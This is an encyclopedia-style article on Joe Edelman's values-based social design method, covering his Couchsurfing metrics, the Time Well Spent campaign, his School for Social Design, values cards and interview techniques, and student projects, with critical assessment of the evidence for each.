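# Joe Edelman's School for Social Design and values-based design practice

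## From Couchsurfing's metrics to a school for designers

Values-based social design is a method for designing apps, organisations, events and other social arrangements around what the people in them find meaningful. Joe Edelman, a designer, programmer and philosopher, developed it after working on success metrics at the travel site Couchsurfing. From about 2017 he taught it in an online school, first called Human Systems and later the School for Social Design. Students learned to interview people about their values, write down each value in a standard form, and redesign products and events so that people could live by those values. Edelman also published a free online textbook on the method. In 2023 he and his colleagues began to turn the interviews into a tool for AI alignment.

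Most of what is known about the method comes from Edelman, his colleagues and his students. Journalists and other organisations have described parts of his earlier career, but claims about the school's size and results come largely from the school itself.

### Couchsurfing and Time Well Spent

Couchsurfing matches travellers who need a place to sleep with people who can offer a couch. Edelman was working there in 2008 and served as its chief technology officer. In a talk, *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations with Meaning*, he recalled that the team tried to maximise the meaningful time users spent with each other, rather than the number of transactions.

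Futurism's *Our Smartphones Should be Enhancing Our Lives, Not Taking Them Over* describes the metric more fully, based on an interview with Max Stossel, a filmmaker who campaigned alongside Edelman. The calculation started from the guest's and host's ratings of the visit, factored in the hours they spent together, and subtracted the time each had spent on the website. An evening of browsing profiles therefore lowered the score, though it would count as a success on a site funded by advertising. Neither Stossel nor Edelman gave the weights of the components or said how the score changed over the years.

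Edelman describes himself in this period as an internet optimist who expected love to replace money as a motive for work. By 2012 he had changed his mind. Facebook's News Feed and YouTube were adding hours of screen time to people's days, and companies were competing for attention itself. He began working with Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google whose 2013 presentation on distraction drew wide notice inside the company, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Tristan Harris*. They called their campaign Time Well Spent. Salon's *A social conscience for the tech industry* (2017) named Harris as the movement's leader and credited Edelman with coining the phrase.

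Accounts of Edelman's role differ slightly. RadicalxChange's short biography, *Joe Edelman*, says he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, the nonprofit that grew out of the campaign and launched in 2018. The Center's *Team and Board* page lists him as a co-founder of Time Well Spent, alongside the former Google employee James Williams.

The phrase began as the name of a metric. Edelman explained the procedure on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 34*). A researcher asks people what they did the day before, picks out a stretch of time, such as an hour on YouTube, and asks whether it was a better use of their time than everything else they could have been doing. If they say yes, the hour counts toward the total. Edelman presented the idea in a 2016 talk and told Rutt that Facebook's News Feed team had adopted it, as had people measuring Siri, Apple's app store and some Google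 products. The Center for Humane Technology also credits the movement with product changes at all three companies. Edelman and the Center both have an interest in the claim, and neither account includes confirmation from the companies.

Edelman also told Rutt about a fault he later found in the survey itself. It relies on people to compare the life they are leading with the life they want, but many judge by standards they have absorbed from others. Someone who believes that a good person is always dieting, exercising and building a side business may approve of a miserable day, which the survey would then count as time well spent. In *Practical Techniques* he went further and called it naive to hope that a better metric would fix social media. He had thought the problem was technological, but he now saw the same loss of meaning in schools, research laboratories and democratic politics, where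 nobody was maximising screen time.

### The chain of bars

Edelman explains what goes wrong with such metrics using an imaginary bar. Its owner wants it to be a good place to relax and connect with friends, and looks for a number that will show whether it is. Beer sales are easy to count, but guests may buy more beer when they are less absorbed in conversation. The number of visitors may depend mostly on location and marketing.

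The difficulty grows when the owner has a network of bars and has to judge them from a dashboard. People who are relaxed and among friends often smile, so the owner installs cameras and has software count smiles per hour. The easiest way for a local manager to raise that number is to bring in a comedian. Guests smile more, though they may talk to each other less. As the bars compete on their scores, some put a drug in the air. Others stop inviting back anyone who brings unsmiling friends and offer half price to those who bring cheerful ones, so smiling becomes an obligation. Smiling can become an obligation even without such rules, as guests leave their gloomier friends at home, smiling becomes a sign of status, and the self-help industry sells courses on being happy in bars.

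The story is invented, and Edelman offers no data from real bars, but it follows a familiar pattern that economists call Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Edelman argues that "a good place to connect with friends" is too vague to measure, so managers measure something clearer that only roughly corresponds to it, and the gap leaves room for manipulation.

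He distinguishes two kinds of manipulation. Behavioural manipulation works on what people do. A manager can force, pressure or steer guests into smiling without improving their evening. The owner can't avoid manipulation by asking guests how they feel or what they want, because feelings and desires are open to psychological manipulation, which makes a certain inner state look like the mark of a good person. People can come to want to be fit, vulnerable or strong because those around them expect it. If a bar scored its guests on openness, they would soon feel they ought to open up.

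Edelman concludes from this that what people care about most must be something other than behaviour, feelings, goals or desires, since all of these can be manipulated. The bar example doesn't establish this. It shows that smiles make a bad target, but happiness could still matter to the guests, since people can be tricked about things that matter a great deal to them. Edelman's own candidate, what a person pays attention to when choosing, can also be manipulated. He acknowledges this and adds further checks on people's reasons and past experience to his written records of values, the "values cards".

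### Goals, preferences, norms and sources of meaning

The method depends on distinguishing several things that people often lump together as "what people want." A goal is something a person wants to get done, such as passing an exam. People would usually reach a goal faster or hand the work to someone else if they could. A preference is a liking for one option over another, such as chocolate cake over other desserts. Some preferences are only about pleasure, while others follow from a long chain of reasoning. For example, a person who loves walking in forests may prefer one presidential candidate because the other might let the forests be cut down.

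A social norm is an expectation that people in a particular setting feel pressure to meet. Edelman's example, from his conversation with Rutt, is the office stand-up meeting, where colleagues learn to get to the point quickly because anyone who rambles wastes the whole team's time. They don't have to find brevity meaningful to do this. In his view, norms arise from coordination problems like this one, and a reformer who ignores the underlying problem will have trouble replacing the norm.

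A source of meaning is a way of living, acting or treating people that a person finds worthwhile in itself, such as being honest with a friend when honesty is difficult. Edelman uses "value" to mean the same thing. He distinguishes values from political causes such as equality or family values, which he calls ideological commitments. These are ideas about how everyone in some setting should behave.

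The same act can fall under more than one heading. A parent may speak honestly to a child to establish that this is an honest family, or because honesty with the child is meaningful in itself. Edelman believes the parent could say afterwards which it was. The podcaster David Wright was less sure. In *Joe Edelman on Designing Meaningful Things* (2022), he reported trying some of the exercises on his in-laws, who easily described meaningful experiences but had trouble telling values from ideologies. Edelman replied that his students also need a lot of analysis before they can separate them. Being a provider, for example, can weigh on a man as an expectation or be one of the most meaningful things in his life.

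Wright also argued that, because behaviour can be observed and inner states cannot, the test of any such method is whether it changes what people do. Edelman answered that behaviour alone is compatible with too many explanations. An economist who infers preferences from choices must conclude that a smoker prefers cigarettes and that a regretful TikTok user prefers TikTok. One can find out that they wish to stop only by listening to them. This is a good reason to ask people questions, but it doesn't show whether their answers about meaning are any more accurate than their answers about how well they spent their time.

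Edelman complains that when designers interview customers about "pain points" or "customer needs", they hear only about goals. He invites his audience to name something they want to finish or delegate in the next day or two, and then something they want to linger over or cherish. Most people can answer both, he says, but they answer the question about tasks faster and in more detail, because they write to-do lists all the time and almost never list things to cherish. Interviewers have had the same practice, so the conversation settles on what both sides can express easily. The makers of an educational platform will then hear about tests and certificates and build for those, although some students came to follow their curiosity. Edelman bases this on what he has noticed when asking such questions, not on a controlled comparison of interview methods.

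### From Human Systems to the School for Social Design

Edelman began teaching his alternative as an online class. He advertised it on the Center for Humane Technology's community forum in *Ready to design humane online spaces?*, an undated post signed "Joe". He described the class as his work on the solution, while Harris raised awareness of the problem. The batch at the time included students from Google, Facebook, Amazon, Khan Academy and the Sorbonne. One person who replied had taken the class and was already training to teach it.

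The school probably started in about 2017, though the exact date is uncertain. The best dated evidence is a copy of its web page from 19 August 2020, Human Systems (2020), which mentions three years spent improving the trainings. Edelman has also described an eight-year quest that ended in 2022, but this would include his earlier work on metrics. The 2020 page also gives the clearest figure for students, more than 300 "well-positioned product people". This is the school's own count of its alumni, and the school did not say how many had completed a full course. A later page gives the number only as "hundreds".

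Besides its school, Human Systems ran a weekly online club where designers presented their work for criticism, and it hired out teams to warn companies which of their users' or workers' values a planned change might suppress. Its *Older Fundraising Material* describes a long-term ambition to offer "life meaning insurance", in which members would pay a monthly fee and the organisation would help them find a new community, job or home when they needed one.

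The school had been renamed the School for Social Design by September 2021, when Edelman published the *Book Introduction* to his free textbook, *Values-Based Social Design*. He addressed it to "people who make things out of people", by which he meant the makers of social networks, company policies, clubs, classroom exercises and monasteries. The textbook has three units. "What's Meaningful?" deals with recognising and recording values, "Making Spaces" with design, and "Measurement and Scale" with larger systems.

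Edelman kept changing the course. In his newsletter, he announced five changes in September 2021 and a new format in May 2022, and by August 2022 he was recruiting for separate batches of Unit 1. That October, he told Wright that the first month covered measuring meaning and the second covered design. Few of the school's pages are dated, so it is hard to match each announcement to a format, but two price lists show how much the teaching changed. Human Systems' *HS101 Deluxe*, from around 2020, cost $2,000 and took about 26 hours, seven of them one-to-one with a teacher.

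An undated course page of the School for Social Design describes a five-week introduction that cost $700. Students were to set aside five hours a week, about the same total as before, but they now learned in groups of six. Each group spent nine hours with an instructor and at least another seven practising together. Students first took a kind of personality test to identify where in their lives "crowding out" occurred, meaning that goals, expectations or outside pressures pushed a value out of their attention. The school adapted the course to the result, and Edelman answered questions over Telegram. The introduction only covered how to name one's own sources of meaning, and later units covered making products for other people.

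Another format gave each student a personal guide and built the course around projects the student already had. The school's example was Stephany, who wanted to improve how communities deal with death. She also designed organisational processes for a company in Kenya and planned unusual dinner parties in several cities to help her decide where to live. Before she paid anything, the school interviewed her about who these projects were for, how they might go wrong and which values might guide them. She thought that families facing a critical illness and children who had lost a sibling were poorly served, and that rituals continuing the dead person's practices might help. One value for the dinners was that guests should feel supported by the host's plan and know they had a part in it.

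The school then wrote her a plan of roughly three months. In the first month she would learn to put values into words, practise interviewing for one to three hours a week, and ask bereaved people what they had found meaningful and what help they had lacked. She would spend the next six weeks on prototypes. Stephany already had a feel for the theatrical side of events, so her guide would push her towards things she tended to overlook, such as buddy systems for mourners, or how a group decides what to share about the deceased. In the last two weeks she would talk to experts on grief and on bringing strangers together. Stephany accepted the plan and paid. The school's account describes what she was going to do, but no finished ritual or dinner.

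On 17 January 2023 Edelman released the free talk, telling newsletter subscribers that he had been trying to summarise the school's teaching for years. He also says in the talk that while doing this work he had no academic post or institution behind him, got little support from the foundations and experts he approached, and spent years in poverty.

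## How students learned to identify and write down a value

Before they could interview anyone, students needed a definition of a value precise enough to help them recognise one in another person's story. In the textbook, Edelman introduces his definition with the example of choosing the next day's breakfast at a supermarket. He narrows the options by four criteria. He considers cost, because money is tight that month, and how filling each item is, because he works better after a filling breakfast. He also considers how his body will feel after eating it, and whether the taste might lift him out of his morning routine and into "a reverie of appreciation".

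Edelman calls each of these criteria an attentional policy, meaning something a person routinely looks for when making a certain kind of choice. It resembles an ordinary policy, such as phoning one's mother on Sundays, because the person follows it without weighing the pros and cons each time. An observer could partly check Edelman's policies by watching where he looks and what he puts in his cart. Each policy also started at some point in his life. He may have started considering cost when he walked into the shop and remembered his bank balance, but he began considering how food makes him feel years earlier.

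In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021), an academic draft, Edelman argued that a person's earlier decisions about what to look for reveal more about them than their final choice does. Someone who makes a witty remark to colleagues had already decided to look for witty things to say, and chose from what they found. Attention is limited, so looking for wit leaves less of it for kindness or tact. A policy also has to be specific enough to guide attention. "Be honest" is too vague, because one honest person attends to what they feel about each topic and lets it show, while another watches for false impressions a listener might form and prevents them.

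### Why taste counts and cost does not

Edelman counts only two of the four breakfast policies as sources of meaning: taste and how he feels after eating. To test a policy, he imagines a life in which he never again attended to what it covers. He would not feel diminished if he never thought about price or fullness, but a life in which he never noticed how food tasted or how it left him feeling would seem lesser. He calls policies that pass this test constitutive attentional policies, because the person regards them as part of living well.

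Edelman considers the cost of breakfast for an instrumental reason, based on cause and effect, because spending less will get him through the month. His reason for considering taste is constitutive, meaning that he believes moments of sensual pleasure are part of a good life, much as someone might believe honesty is part of a good friendship. Someone else, who found frugality worthwhile in itself, could count cost as a source of meaning.

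In his academic draft, Edelman adds several questions that an interviewer could use to tell whether someone's policy is constitutive. He compares a driver who watches the road to avoid crashing with a person who has become more honest with friends. The honest person has noticed that the friendship feels closer, that it is easier to think of what to say, and that the friend has been unexpectedly helpful. The interviewer asks each of them to imagine that the reasons they gave no longer applied. If watching the road made no difference to the risk of a crash, the driver would gladly attend to something else. The interviewer can also ask whether they would hand the task to a clone, and whether they keep checking on the result while they act. Someone with a constitutive policy would want to act themselves and wouldn't monitor the result.

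Edelman writes that the answers to these questions "almost always coincide", but he gives no figures. An appendix introduces a sample interview, though the transcript is still marked "to be done".

### How the definition changed

Edelman revised this definition several times. In early notes for the textbook, Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Improvements for Two Things Oft*, he wrote of "intrinsically rewarding" tips about where to direct one's attention. Philosophers often call something intrinsically valuable if people value it for its own sake, and instrumentally valuable if they value it for what it leads to.

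He gave up this wording in Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early draft of the theory. There he imagines that he has kept something from a friend and decides on Monday to be honest, to clear the air. The conversation brings many benefits he hadn't expected, and by Tuesday he has resolved to be honest in all his relationships. One could say that honesty had changed from an instrumental value into an intrinsic one, but Edelman doubted that anyone could systematically separate the two, because honesty still benefited him on Tuesday and he had adopted it for those benefits. By then, though, he no longer depended on any single benefit or kept track of whether it arrived. He called such policies "diffusely beneficial".

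In a June 2021 draft, Edelman (2021) called them "broad-justified" instead and compared the reasons behind them to a star. An employee who speaks carefully has a chain of reasons: careless words would annoy the boss, who might then fire the employee. If one link fails, the case for speaking carefully fails too. The reasons for being honest with friends point in many directions and don't depend on each other, so the case for honesty still holds if one of them proves mistaken.

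By August he had settled on "constitutive". The theory still included diffuse benefits, but now as evidence for a larger conclusion, that honesty belongs in a good friendship. This explains why a person who has reached that conclusion doesn't need to check the benefits each time, which the earlier wording only described.

Students were paying for the course while Edelman made these changes. In the credits to *Practical Techniques*, he admits that for about four years most of them brought him difficult design problems and left with mixed results, at first because the methods were clunky, and later because the teaching was "so-so".

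### What Edelman took from philosophers

Edelman draws mainly on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who wrote about the language people use to judge some options as noble and others as mundane. Edelman took this to mean that people attend to different aspects of a choice, though he acknowledges that Taylor doesn't put it exactly that way. He took from Ruth Chang a more detailed account of how people use such terms to choose, and how a choice can lead them to develop new ones. He links values to action through David Velleman's theory that people use their understanding of themselves, including their values, to make choices. Edelman also credits the psychologist James J. Gibson's work on attention in perception.

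The case for collecting values was influenced by the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a record of people's choices is not enough information for good social decisions. His alternative, the capability approach, considers whether people can live in ways that matter to them. Edelman agrees with the criticism but finds the alternative inadequate for social apps, because its descriptions of how people live are too coarse to guide a recommender system from one click to the next. They also don't distinguish what people find meaningful from what they do because of social norms.

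*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper on AI and institutions, also draws on Taylor and Chang. It gives a shorter definition of values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Edelman had set aside the word "criteria" in the textbook. He regarded criteria and policies as interchangeable, since applying a criterion is something a person does when choosing.

### The values card

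Students recorded each value on a card, with a short title to help people remember it. The middle of the card lists what the person attends to and chooses by. The bottom gives some of the diffuse reasons for living that way, written as how "life gets" when the person does. *Writing out a value* gives an alternative format that also includes the context, because a person may want to be kind among friends and ruthless in a martial arts class.

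Edelman uses two kinds of creativity to show why it matters to list what a person attends to. Bilal loves to trade exciting ideas that build on each other. He attends to the rhythm of the conversation, the reactions he gets and whether he has found the right companion. Florencia has enough of that in her life and wants to do deep work. She attends to her longest-lasting curiosities, how she can study them over time and where she can pursue them. Both would say that they value creativity, but Bilal needs a sociable place with low stakes, while Florencia needs quiet and companions who know her work well. A designer who knew only that someone valued "creativity" could easily build the wrong place for them. In the *Two Types of* exercise from Values-Based Data Science & Design, students practised splitting a single word into two values, each with its own context, policy and source of meaning.

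To fill in the middle of a card, a student recalled a meaningful experience, listed everything they had attended to, and kept only what made the experience meaningful. Edelman's example is cycling fast through Berlin. His card includes the blur of trees and streetlights and the faces he glimpses as he passes. It leaves out his route and the cars around him, even though he has to watch them.

Students often wrote values too vaguely or poetically. Another mistake was to name an obstacle instead of a value, as in "not having to worry about how I look". The remedy was to ask how the person could be once the worry was gone. The title of a value could be as personal as the writer liked. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Evaluate Values at Meaning Supplies* lists cards such as "epistemic humility", "sweet chilling" and "love my turtle".

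A finished card had to pass three checks. The middle of the card had to match what the person actually paid attention to and used to make choices. Their reasons for the value had to be diffuse, like those at the bottom of the card, because a single sharp reason, such as pleasing someone, suggests a goal. Finally, the person had to connect the value to meaningful experiences of their own, which ruled out ideals they had only heard about.

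### From an emotion to a value

Many people can't name their values when asked directly, so students learned to start from feelings. Edelman holds that every emotion points to a way the person wants to live. Anger suggests that something is blocking that way of living, fear suggests that something threatens it, and gratitude suggests that a fortunate event has brought it closer.

Students first tried the exercise on themselves, setting aside about an hour. They recalled a recent situation that had upset them, avoiding old traumas, and wrote down their clearest emotion and its immediate cause. In a longer version, they also listed the goals and expectations on their minds at the time, since these might have crowded out the value. They then found the emotion on a chart, which showed how it was likely related to a value and listed a few questions to ask.

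In one of the textbook's examples, Aisha felt frustrated because people were late. According to the chart, frustration means that something seemed to block her value, or that the value needed protection. The interviewer therefore asks her what is worth protecting, which way of living is blocked, and which way of being has no space here. The example ends before she answers, but another worksheet continues the same situation and gives the value as "treating my time as sacred".

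To turn this phrase into a card, the interviewer would have to find out what Aisha attends to when she treats time as sacred. For example, she might look for moments when everyone in the room is fully present, or for the one conversation that most deserves the hour. Or she might just believe that people ought to be punctual, which would make it a norm. The school's teachers suggested asking whether she felt everyone else had to live this way too. If she did, it was probably an expectation she had absorbed.

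### When the interviewee gets stuck

If the chart's questions didn't work, the interviewer could choose from eight follow-ups in *Question for stories from negative emotions*. One reverses a negative self-image. If someone says they felt weak, the interviewer asks what their strong self is like and how that self approaches things. Another removes an outside pressure. If someone kept quiet for fear of losing their job, the interviewer asks how they would have acted if they had known the job was safe.

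Some people keep going over the details of one story. The interviewer asks them about other times, including better ones. For example, someone who felt that their presence didn't matter recalls a time when it did. Others find it easier to see values in someone they admire, so they describe how that person would have handled the situation. This can go wrong if they use their image of that person to put pressure on themselves. The interviewer then has to bring the conversation back to a value or try something else.

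In the remaining follow-ups, the interviewer asks what advice the person would give their former self, asks what was worth loving in the situation, or compares the person's value with one of the interviewer's own. The last follow-up is for emotions that seem too large for the event. With permission, the interviewer asks about the earliest time the person felt that way and has them tell the story as if it had happened to someone else. Interviewers without professional training were not allowed to offer advice and had to make clear that the person could stop.

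### The team game

Students also practised interviewing as a team, using a game called the *Values elicitation technique*, or VET. The interview usually starts with a meaningful moment that lasted between five minutes and an hour. One member leads the questioning, and another takes over about every five minutes. Everyone else listens and sorts the interviewee's words into three columns: the context, what the person attended to, and why attending to it felt meaningful.

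Each listener tries to combine the columns into a sentence of the form "When I approach this context with an eye for these things, life gets this way." The first to succeed interrupts and runs a value check, using much the same criteria as for the cards. The interviewee says when they really attend to this, and whether they would still live this way if any one benefit disappeared. The team then returns to the original story and asks whether it would still have been meaningful if the interviewee had been paying attention to something else. If the answer is no, the team has found the story's main value. Otherwise, it revises or discards the sentence. Beginners might need an hour to find one good value, but the school estimated that practice could cut this to ten minutes.

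The *VET Interview Worksheet* that students filled in fits the theory poorly in that it is worded the way people normally state a goal. Its third column is headed "I get this feeling / result", and it ends with a sentence to complete, "When … I will … To …". *Writing out a value* taught students to suspect a goal whenever the attention was a cause and the meaning its effect. A beginner who followed the worksheet closely could therefore easily write down the kind of motive that the value check was supposed to remove.

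### Objections to the theory and the interview

The line between constitutive and instrumental policies is less sharp than the breakfast example suggests. Spencer Greenberg, a podcast host who uses the term "intrinsic values" in his own work, pressed Edelman on this in Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024). Edelman replied that instrumental to intrinsic is "a bit of a spectrum", with a dense core of ways of living that support each other. He put having a spouse about halfway along, because people value a set of ways of relating and connecting, and in practice a life partner is the best way to have them all. In the textbook he had argued that the two also differ in kind, because people reason about them differently. The distinction is still useful, but two interviewers could sort borderline cases differently.

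Greenberg also offered longevity as a counterexample. Some people think it would be terrible to die suddenly and painlessly, while others would mind only the effect on those left behind. Edelman wasn't sure how to classify this difference, but didn't think it was one in sources of meaning. He wanted to find a choice that would feel meaningful to the person, because looking for values in behaviour is a way of checking that they are real. This check can miss things that people care about deeply but that seldom guide their choices. Edelman accepted a similar omission in *Two Things Oft Called Values*, where a woman named Carla is so used to being vulnerable with friends that she no longer has to attend to it. Her vulnerability wouldn't count as one of her values, even though it is important to her.

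Goals are a harder problem, since many people find it meaningful to work towards one. Edelman considers Andrew, an imaginary campaigner who is honest because he thinks dishonesty is undermining democracy. Andrew would call this meaningful, but Edelman traces the meaning to a different policy, "taking action, grappling with the biggest problem he sees in the world". He suggests asking whether the campaign felt less meaningful when this was missing, and whether tackling a big problem felt meaningful without the campaign. These are sensible questions, and a real person's answers could count against the theory. But an interviewer who looks for a policy behind every meaningful goal will usually find one.

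People may also not know what they attend to. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in an influential paper that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and invent explanations afterwards. A more recent study, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), found more self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between these reports and weights calculated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, though it varied widely between people. Observers who saw the same choices were less accurate, which suggests that participants had some direct knowledge of how they had chosen.

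That makes it reasonable to ask people about attention, but the questions in Edelman's interviews are harder to answer. Morris and colleagues supplied the list of attributes and asked about choices people had just made. A student's interviewee has to describe, in their own words, a moment that may be years old, and then judge why it mattered. Edelman concedes in his academic draft that providing information about values takes more introspection and articulacy than providing information about preferences, and that information about values is much harder to verify.

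The textbook includes ways to catch false answers. In Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Footnotes 2*, Edelman warns that people lie to themselves and others about their policies. Someone may claim that when they take out the rubbish, they monitor their effect on global ecosystems. An interviewer can ask how they do this, and whether they would still bother if their environmentalist friends were certain to like them anyway. A person who really has a policy should also know when it doesn't apply and what it replaced.

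These questions give the interviewer a lot of influence over the answers. Someone has to guide people towards a value, because they "usually resort to talking about goals, norms, rules or slogans", according to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a later paper on the AI version of the interviews. But asking Aisha which way of living is blocked assumes that one is. The follow-up in which interviewers describe their own value is riskier. If an interviewer explains what authenticity means to them, a polite interviewee may just agree. The textbook's justification is that it gives the person something to disagree with. The team game adds another pressure, because it rewards whoever completes a sentence first and then has that player check it.

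The main safeguard is the interviewee's right to reject the result. Interviewers keep the person's own phrases where they can, repeat their notes at each step and ask what fits and what to discard. Interviewees should notice a value that feels wrong, but they are less likely to reject an inaccurate one that sounds flattering. Having two teams interview the same person separately and then comparing the cards would be a better test, but Edelman's academic draft reports no such comparison.

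## Designing for a value, and what happened in companies and projects

A values card lists what someone wants to be able to pay attention to. The designer then has to work out which parts of a product or event should leave room for that attention, and what gets in its way. In *Practical Techniques*, Edelman demonstrates this with a retreat for scientists who value deep work, meaning years of effort on something that may never succeed. Their card includes curiosities they are ready to pursue for months without quick results, research methods that make progress on them, and colleagues they can think with patiently. It also includes days open enough and places quiet enough for the work.

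### Funnels, tubes and spaces

The designer starts by following one participant, a scientist, through the retreat and drawing each stage. The scientist applies, pays, arrives, attends a welcome ceremony and chooses a room, then spends the rest of the week working in the library, talking in the tea room, eating and resting.

Edelman sorts such stages into funnels, tubes and spaces. A funnel moves everyone to the same goal, like a supermarket checkout. A tube, such as Amazon or a Google search, speeds each person to their own goal. In a space, people explore or live by their values, as they might at a jam session or around a campfire. To tell them apart, the designer asks whether people would speed up the activity if they could. A scientist would want to finish the application form in half the time, but wouldn't want to rush a good conversation at tea. A space doesn't have to be pleasant, and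 Edelman's examples include the confession booth.

Many products combine tubes and spaces. A messaging app is a tube for someone who opens it to send one message, and a space for someone thinking about which friends to stay in touch with. Edelman believes designers often have a choice even where the goal seems obvious. Advertisers want as many people as possible to see their promoted tweets, but an analytics tool could also give them a space to explore their audience and build a rapport with it.

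The designer writes a goal beside each funnel on the retreat diagram and checks that hosts and participants share it. The designer also gives each space a value, such as deep work for the library and tea room. Participants can then say whether they can attend to what is on the card while they are in the space, and what would help if they can't. Edelman calls this the heart of his method.

### Funders and politeness at the retreat

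Goals from one stage can carry over into the next. If the welcome ceremony comes before the scientists have chosen their rooms, some may spend it worrying about getting a good one. Edelman advises settling such goals before people enter a space, so here the scientists should choose their rooms before the ceremony.

Funders are a bigger problem. If they stay all week, scientists who need money will network with them and neglect deep work, which could spoil both the library and the tea room. Edelman would invite the funders for a single day, preferably the first.

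Norms can crowd out a value too. Scientists may spend the week acting interested in everyone else's work because they feel politeness obliges them to. The host can try to set a different expectation, but should also check whether any of the week's arrangements encourage the politeness. For example, if participants rate one another at the end and the ratings have consequences, they have a good reason to be polite all week.

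### The steps before deep work

Removing these pressures is not enough if a scientist has no lasting question to work on, or nobody to discuss it with. Edelman uses the term "hard steps" for the difficult things a person must manage before living by a value. He finds them by working backwards in time. At each point he asks what options, information and skill the person needed to attend to the right things, and what arrangements or bold action they needed in order to choose.

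A scientist doing deep work typically spends the day thinking about a question, challenging colleagues and running experiments. Earlier, they had to recruit those colleagues by learning what questions they had and whether they could talk productively together. Before that, they had to devise experiments and arrange a life with enough free time. They also had to discover their deepest curiosities, guess which would last and commit to them. Even earlier, they probably had to network and show their qualifications to win a job or grant. Funders would ruin the tea room, but they can help with this hard step, which is a good reason to give them a day instead of leaving them out.

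Edelman uses the list to improve the retreat. A workshop could help participants find their deepest questions and judge which will last. A daily meeting could help them devise experiments, and coaching could teach them to give feedback. Before arriving, each scientist could describe a perfect day for deep work, which the organisers would try to provide. In the tea room, everyone could wear a badge showing their questions.

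Edelman admits that these ideas may seem obvious, but says they become obvious only after a designer has thought through the hard steps. He doesn't compare them with what an experienced organiser would have suggested without the list. Deep work is one of his own values, so he could describe its history himself. For other people's values, the School for Social Design taught students to collect such "backstories" from users or employees and draw general conclusions from them.

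Students then sketched several ways to support the value. The School for Social Design made them try directions they would normally overlook, including relationships, settings, timing, the shape of a social network and how a group recognises good work. The school had noticed that blockchain designers, for example, tend to think mainly about incentives.

### The same steps on Twitter

Edelman argues that hard steps belong to the value, so a designer can reuse them in other settings. His example is Twitter. He calls its short posts "kind of the opposite of deep work", though he has found colleagues there.

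He imagines Andy Matuschak, who gave him notes on the talk, looking at one of his own tweets. In a box underneath, Twitter asks whether his thinking on the topic has evolved. Matuschak selects the tweets that led up to this one, names the users who helped him change his mind, and perhaps adds a note on what changed. Twitter then publishes the result as an "evolution thread".

The feature addresses the steps in finding colleagues. Readers can see which questions Matuschak has worked on for a long time and how diligently. The people he names learn that their feedback was useful, and others can study that feedback as an example. At the retreat, the badges and the coaching served the same purposes.

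This is a mock-up, and Edelman reports no trial of it. He also skips the part of his own method that asks what might crowd out deep work once the threads exist. People could start to pursue public credit, replying to well-known users in the hope of being named or exaggerating how much their own views had changed.

### Couchsurfing, Facebook and Apple

Edelman's longest-standing example of use in a company is Couchsurfing. In an undated CV, he writes that he "invented the metrics and dashboards that drove the organization". In his TED talk *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, Harris dates Couchsurfing's metric to 2007 and calls it "net orchestrated conviviality", though he doesn't mention Edelman. Harris describes the result as good hours that would never have existed without the site. But his calculation doesn't estimate how travellers would otherwise have spent their evenings,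 and some would have had a good time anyway.

Edelman told Clearer Thinking that Couchsurfing was "much more meaningful on the median than Airbnb", and that it was easy to survey both groups and see this. He gave no figures. Even if he is right, the metric may not explain the difference, because people who choose a stranger's couch may be looking for company more often than people who rent a room. In every account, Couchsurfing measured good time together, but all the accounts come from Edelman and his collaborators, and none shows that the metric improved anyone's stay.

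Edelman's biographies repeat, with varying strength, the claim he made to Rutt about Facebook and Apple. RadicalxChange says only that teams at both companies adopted his metrics. His biography on the Clearer Thinking podcast credits him with inventing "the meaning-based metrics used at CouchSurfing, Facebook, and Apple", but he and the host never discuss this in the episode. His Alignment Forum profile makes the strongest claim, that his metrics "led directly to changes in the ranking functions" of Facebook's News Feed, Apple's App Store and other products. None of the three says which team used which question, when, or what changed as a result.

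Facebook took up the phrase "time well spent". In January 2018, Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* reported that the company had begun to favour posts from friends and family in the News Feed and show less from publishers and brands. An article in The Verge, republished by techyes, quotes Zuckerberg's hope that "Facebook is time well spent" and says that the company had co-opted the campaign's thesis. Edelman responded with two critical essays. These sources confirm that Facebook borrowed the slogan, which INET's *How do you ethically steer the thoughts and actions* attributes to Harris, but they do not show that it ranked posts using Edelman's survey.

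Even confirmation from the companies would be weak evidence about the school's design method, since a company can run the survey without writing a values card or listing any hard steps.

### What the students built

The best-described company project is a major redesign of even.com's financial app, which the School for Social Design says was led by a student named Will. The earlier app was designed to help users get a low-cost loan, and the new one was for users who wanted to become "financially empowered". The school says its methods let the company define what this meant to users, test the redesign against that definition, and monitor the values in surveys and dashboards. The school doesn't publish the values, the survey questions or any results, so readers can't tell whether users felt more empowered or borrowed less.

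In *Practical Techniques*, Edelman admits that the students mostly left with mixed results, and he names even.com among their employers. He doesn't say whether Will's redesign had mixed results.

The talk also names six people who use the method, each in a single sentence:

- Ryan Mather made a day planner that helps him and others live by what they find meaningful.
- Wiley Webb made a financial planning app for people trying to get their families out of poverty.
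- Catherine Bui was making dating events.
- Jason Benn was making "the neighborhood", a community of group houses in San Francisco with its own online network and funding structure.
- Serj Hunt was making environments for living and learning.
- Miho Soon was reimagining financial systems.

Edelman describes only the planner and the financial app as finished. He doesn't say how many people used either, whether couples who met at Bui's events stayed together, or whether anyone in Benn's group houses found life there more meaningful. Elsewhere in the talk, he says he saw Adam, Rhys and Josh change policies in schools, research labs and companies, but he doesn't say what the policies were. These examples are evidence that students applied the method to real projects, but not that the results were better than what the same people would have made without it.

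*Choices, Values, and Interfaces* (2019), an outside account from the Psychology of Technology Institute, reports that Edelman was teaching designers around the world and explains his criticism that YouTube maximises watch time without knowing why people came. It doesn't describe anything his students had made.

### Comparison with value sensitive design

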